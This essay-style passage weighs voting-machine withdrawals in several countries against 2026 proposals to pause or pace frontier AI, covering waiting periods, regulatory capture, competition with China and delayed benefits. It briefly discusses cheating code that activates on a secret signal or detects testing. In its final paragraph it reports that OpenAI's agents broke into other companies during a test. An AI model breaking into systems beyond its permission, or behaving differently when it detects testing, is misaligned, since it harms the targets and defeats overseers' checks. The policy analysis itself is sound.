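The table compares the voting cases with a welfare algorithm, a medical system, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) that people use through a company's servers, and a model whose weights (the numbers set in training) anyone can download.

| Circumstance in the voting cases | Welfare algorithm | Medical system | Frontier model online | Public weights |
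|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, working fallback | Yes, if the agency keeps its caseworkers | Yes, where clinicians are available | Usually the previous model | The previous model, but only before publication |
| State controls use | Yes | Mostly, through licences | Partly, through the company | Hardly, after publication |
| Natural stopping points | Few | Licence renewals | Release of a new model | Publication only |
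| Small losses for companies | Usually | Varies | No | Varies |
| No country falls behind by waiting | Yes | Mostly | Disputed | Disputed |

Welfare algorithms are the closest AI parallel to voting computers, because an agency can switch off its own system and no foreign rival gains when it does. But an agency that has dismissed its caseworkers can't return to human decisions in three weeks, which is how long Dutch towns took to return to voting by pencil.

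If a medical AI is stopped, the alternative depends on where patients live. In Utah, physicians can take over the prescriptions an AI handles today. Where patients have no one else to see, stopping the AI leaves them without care, and a regulator has to count that harm too.

If a new frontier model is delayed, most customers can keep using the previous one, which is a better fallback than critics or makers usually mention. Delaying a release is therefore much less disruptive than withdrawing a model people depend on. A state can also enforce a delay against a company within its jurisdiction because the model runs on the company's own servers, but it cannot recall the copies once the model's weights are public.

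Officials could also stop using voting machines between elections, when the machines stood idle for months, and change the method before the next vote. AI systems run every day, so a law has to create opportunities to stop, for example through licences that expire or a compulsory wait before a new model's first use.

The largest difference between the voting cases and AI is competition. The Dutch withdrawal of voting machines hurt two suppliers, but other countries gained no advantage over the Netherlands by counting votes faster. The most capable AI models are the main products of some very large companies, and governments expect these models to affect military and economic power. The limited harm from the voting pauses is therefore good evidence about pausing welfare algorithms but poor evidence about pausing frontier models.

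### Brazil and India

The countries that stopped using voting computers were mostly rich and ran paper elections well. Brazil and India, two of the largest democracies, have kept theirs, so considering only the countries that stopped would overstate how readily democracies give up the machines.

Brazil introduced voting computers in 1996 and has used them nationwide since 2000. With the earlier paper ballots, voters in legislative elections had to write down a candidate's name or number, and many ballots ended up blank or invalid. In a 2015 study, the economist Thomas Fujiwara compared towns just above and just below the size that qualified for the machines in 1998. He found that the machines reduced blank and invalid ballots by more than a tenth of turnout, mainly by helping less educated people cast a valid vote.

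The Brazilian machines keep no paper record that the voter can check. When voting ends, each machine prints its totals, which officials post at the polling place and publish online, so anyone can add them up. That check can catch an error in the addition but not a machine that recorded votes wrongly. Specialists are allowed to inspect the code and attack the machines in public tests. On election day, officials pick machines at random and cast known votes on them in front of cameras.

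In 2022 Brazil tried a version of the test in which real voters unlocked the test machines with their fingerprints, which makes it harder for a program to detect that it is being tested. This version would still miss a program that cheats only after a secret signal, like the one the Dutch campaigners described.

In 2020, Brazil's Supreme Court struck down a law requiring printed votes, citing ballot secrecy, although the German court had seen no conflict between secrecy and letting voters check their votes privately. In August 2021, while President Jair Bolsonaro was attacking the voting machines, deputies voted 229 to 218 for a constitutional amendment to require printed votes, short of the 308 votes it needed. Bolsonaro produced no proof of fraud, and his attacks made a reasonable technical demand look like an attempt to discredit the next election.

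India has used voting computers nationwide since the 2004 general election. Under the paper system, gangs sometimes seized polling stations and stuffed the ballot boxes. The machines slow ballot stuffing because they accept only a few votes a minute. In 2010 a group that included Gonggrijp, the Dutch campaigner, and Halderman, who later studied the Estonian system, showed how someone with access to an Indian machine could alter its results.

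In 2013 India's Supreme Court ordered the electoral commission to introduce a paper trail in stages. A printer now shows the voter a slip behind glass for about seven seconds before the slip drops into a sealed box. Since 2019, officials have counted the slips from five randomly chosen polling stations in each state assembly constituency. In April 2024 the court refused to order a count of all the slips.

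Counting five machines per assembly constituency is a fairly strong check for a national seat but a weak one for a state seat. If someone has rigged a tenth of the machines in an assembly constituency, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. A seat in the national parliament usually covers several such constituencies. With seven, officials count 35 machines, and the chance rises to about 97 per cent.

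Brazil and India weaken the claim that democracies give up technology they cannot verify, since Brazil has kept machines whose record no voter can check. Returning to paper would have brought back problems that the two countries had introduced machines to solve, which may explain why the Netherlands and Germany acted differently. India's solution, an independent record and a random check, suits AI systems that replace a poor human service. If an agency's officials decided cases unfairly before it bought an algorithm, the agency should not simply return to the old way, but it can have people independently decide a random sample of cases and compare their decisions with the algorithm's.

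### Proposals to slow AI in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories said that each company and country is under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*).

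The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the signatories' request as one for brakes that people could use if necessary, rather than an immediate stop, and notes that the signatories disagree among themselves. The Swiss experience supports this modest request. The Federal Chancellery could reject Swiss Post's system on the day researchers published its flaw because the law already required approval. A government that waits until it finds a dangerous fault to design an approval process will be much slower.

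In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the AI companies to coordinate. On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In an essay that day, Amodei wrote that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm that they are safe, not halting training or technical progress.

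*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes a law that includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with employee-level access, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the most advanced development. The speed limit would require a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones.

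This waiting period resembles the voting cases in that it restricts what a company does with a finished model, since internal use counts as deployment here. It also gives examiners a fixed time to work. But Swiss Post had to meet the federal requirements before cantons could use its system again, while a wait that ends automatically after 90 days does not require the company to show anything. That requirement would have to come from the plan's other elements. Amodei would let the government block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk.

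The delay would also be short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would postpone fully automated AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months. Research would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly weaker than the delayed one. Both estimates come from versions of the same forecasting model, so they don't independently confirm each other, though they roughly agree.

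Amodei had hoped in September for an extra year or two. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days, which Gould and Bostock estimate would delay superintelligence by 37 days if it applied throughout. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate and wants the companies to stop. The 14-day wait is still useful as a test of whether a company can keep such a promise. But it gives examiners little time to find a serious flaw, since researchers needed about five weeks to find the Swiss shuffling flaw in code they could read.

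### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a large company can spread over one family of models but a small company with many custom models cannot.

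The voting cases partly support Sacks. After Switzerland demanded complete verifiability, only Swiss Post was still investing in a system, and the officials in charge said one that met the requirement was demanding and expensive to build. The Dutch case shows another kind of capture, in which the only testing institute had helped write the rules it applied. Companies that now write AI safety standards could gain similar influence over those standards.

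But the safeguards may still be necessary even if the charge is true. A voting system whose count cannot be verified is unfit for an election, even if only one company can afford to build a better one. For AI, lawmakers can limit the problem by applying the costliest rules only to models above a high capability threshold. Amodei's waiting period covers only frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. Such a threshold would exempt most of the small custom models Sacks has in mind, but it would also miss a small downloadable model that turned out to be dangerous.

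Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI in September that they were free to slow down on their own (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In his view, they needed neither an exemption from competition law nor a government approval process, because product liability and market pressure already discipline them. The European Union will apply strict liability to software from 9 December 2026, so injured people there will not have to prove the maker was at fault.

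Liability works when people can see that a product has injured them. It would have done nothing about a rigged Dutch voting computer, because nobody could have shown that the machine had changed a vote. A person wrongly flagged by a secret welfare algorithm has the same difficulty proving harm. Liability also comes too late for a catastrophe that the company could never pay for. It complements approval well for ordinary products, but it cannot replace approval where harm is hidden or enormous.

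### Foreign competition

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland also takes competition with China seriously, but he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an agreement. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown by the United States alone would end too early. If China refused an agreement, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

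Much of their disagreement is about how long safety research needs. The American lead might cover a year or two, but no domestic law can provide ten years. The voting cases offer no evidence on this, because Switzerland could take four years to rebuild its system without worrying that a neighbour would finish first.

Grace's examples are more relevant. She points out that countries barely pursue human cloning or genetically altering people, even though doing so might make them more competitive and no explicit agreement forbids it. That is encouraging, but any competitive gain from cloning would take decades to appear, while a company or state can use a better AI model as soon as it is ready. The states on Maas's list that abandoned nuclear programmes gave up a more immediate advantage. But several other states did build the bomb, and if a single AI developer could cause a catastrophe, restraint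 by most developers is not enough to prevent one.

The competition argument also has limited reach because it is about frontier AI development. It has little bearing on whether a Dutch town should use an algorithm to look for benefit fraud, or whether an American state should let an AI renew prescriptions. Competition with China is therefore not a good reason for a government to avoid an audit of its welfare system.

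### Delayed benefits

Slowing AI may also postpone cures and other benefits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years if it went well but kill everyone with probability x. Launching it increases life expectancy if

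(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If it would raise life expectancy to only 60 years, the same calculation gives a limit of 33 per cent. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much longer people would live. It also counts only people who are alive now, so the loss of all later generations has no weight in it. Bostrom chose this perspective deliberately and leaves the wider one for later work.

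The first calculation compares launching at once with never launching, but most proposals to slow AI concern delay. If superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, an assumption that favours speed, about 15 million people would die during a 90-day delay, or roughly 0.2 per cent of the world's population. By that crude measure, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance that everyone dies by more than about 0.2 percentage points. Whether 90 days of examination would achieve this is unknown, but the threshold is low for anyone who thinks the risk is substantial.

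Bostrom's model sometimes favours delay. The best delay is often zero when the initial risk is low, and usually less than ten years when it is higher. For many settings he recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as mostly a defence of rushing and finds that position abhorrent. On pausing before deployment, Bostrom is closer to the voting authorities than to those who would release a model as soon as it is ready.

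Grace cites the American ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria to show that governments do hold back valuable technology. The ban lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The case also shows how much harm a ban can do when there is no good alternative and nobody is obliged to review it.

### Public uses, powerful models and development

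The voting cases justify pausing a particular public use of AI when the agency cannot tell whether the system has treated people wrongly and a tolerable alternative exists. A fraud-detection system that keeps no record of why it flagged someone meets the first condition, and ordinary casework is usually a tolerable alternative. The pause should apply only to that use, not to every algorithm the government runs. Where the old procedure was itself bad, India's approach of keeping the machines in use with an independent record is a better model than the Dutch withdrawal.

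The case for conditional release of powerful models is weaker but still considerable. The Swiss procedure supports making the operator supply evidence before each expansion. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, now propose something similar, with shared limits on capability and companies proving their safeguards before crossing the next one. Earlier proposals often required evidence of danger before a pause, rather than evidence of safety before an expansion. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Under that rule, a company that detected nothing could continue.

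No exact test can show that a general-purpose model's safeguards work. Lifland therefore expects judgements about risk to be disputed, and prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Such a cap resembles the Swiss limit on the share of voters who may vote online, because it limits exposure without requiring officials to know how dangerous the system is. However, it gives developers no reward for making safer systems.

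Permission matters most before a company publishes a model's weights, and this is also where the companies' critics are most suspicious. Supporters of open models published a rival letter in July. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign it but said it had never advocated a ban on open weights. Requiring a review of weights before publication would not be a ban, but it would burden small developers unless it applied only to very capable models.

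The voting cases give little support to halting AI development. They concerned only the use of voting systems, and the Swiss pause was useful largely because Swiss Post kept developing its system, so those who want a halt need another argument. A 2025 statement, quoted in Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. Unlike the French freeze on voting machines, the statement sets conditions for ending the prohibition, but it does not specify who would decide whether they had been met.

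According to *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026), some people inside the companies hold a similar view. They believe their employers should stop training new models entirely, because nobody has found a technical way to control the most advanced ones. This concern has no parallel in the voting cases, because a voting computer could do no harm before an election. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, broke into other companies during a test. Controlling deployment cannot prevent serious harm that a system causes before anyone decides to deploy it.
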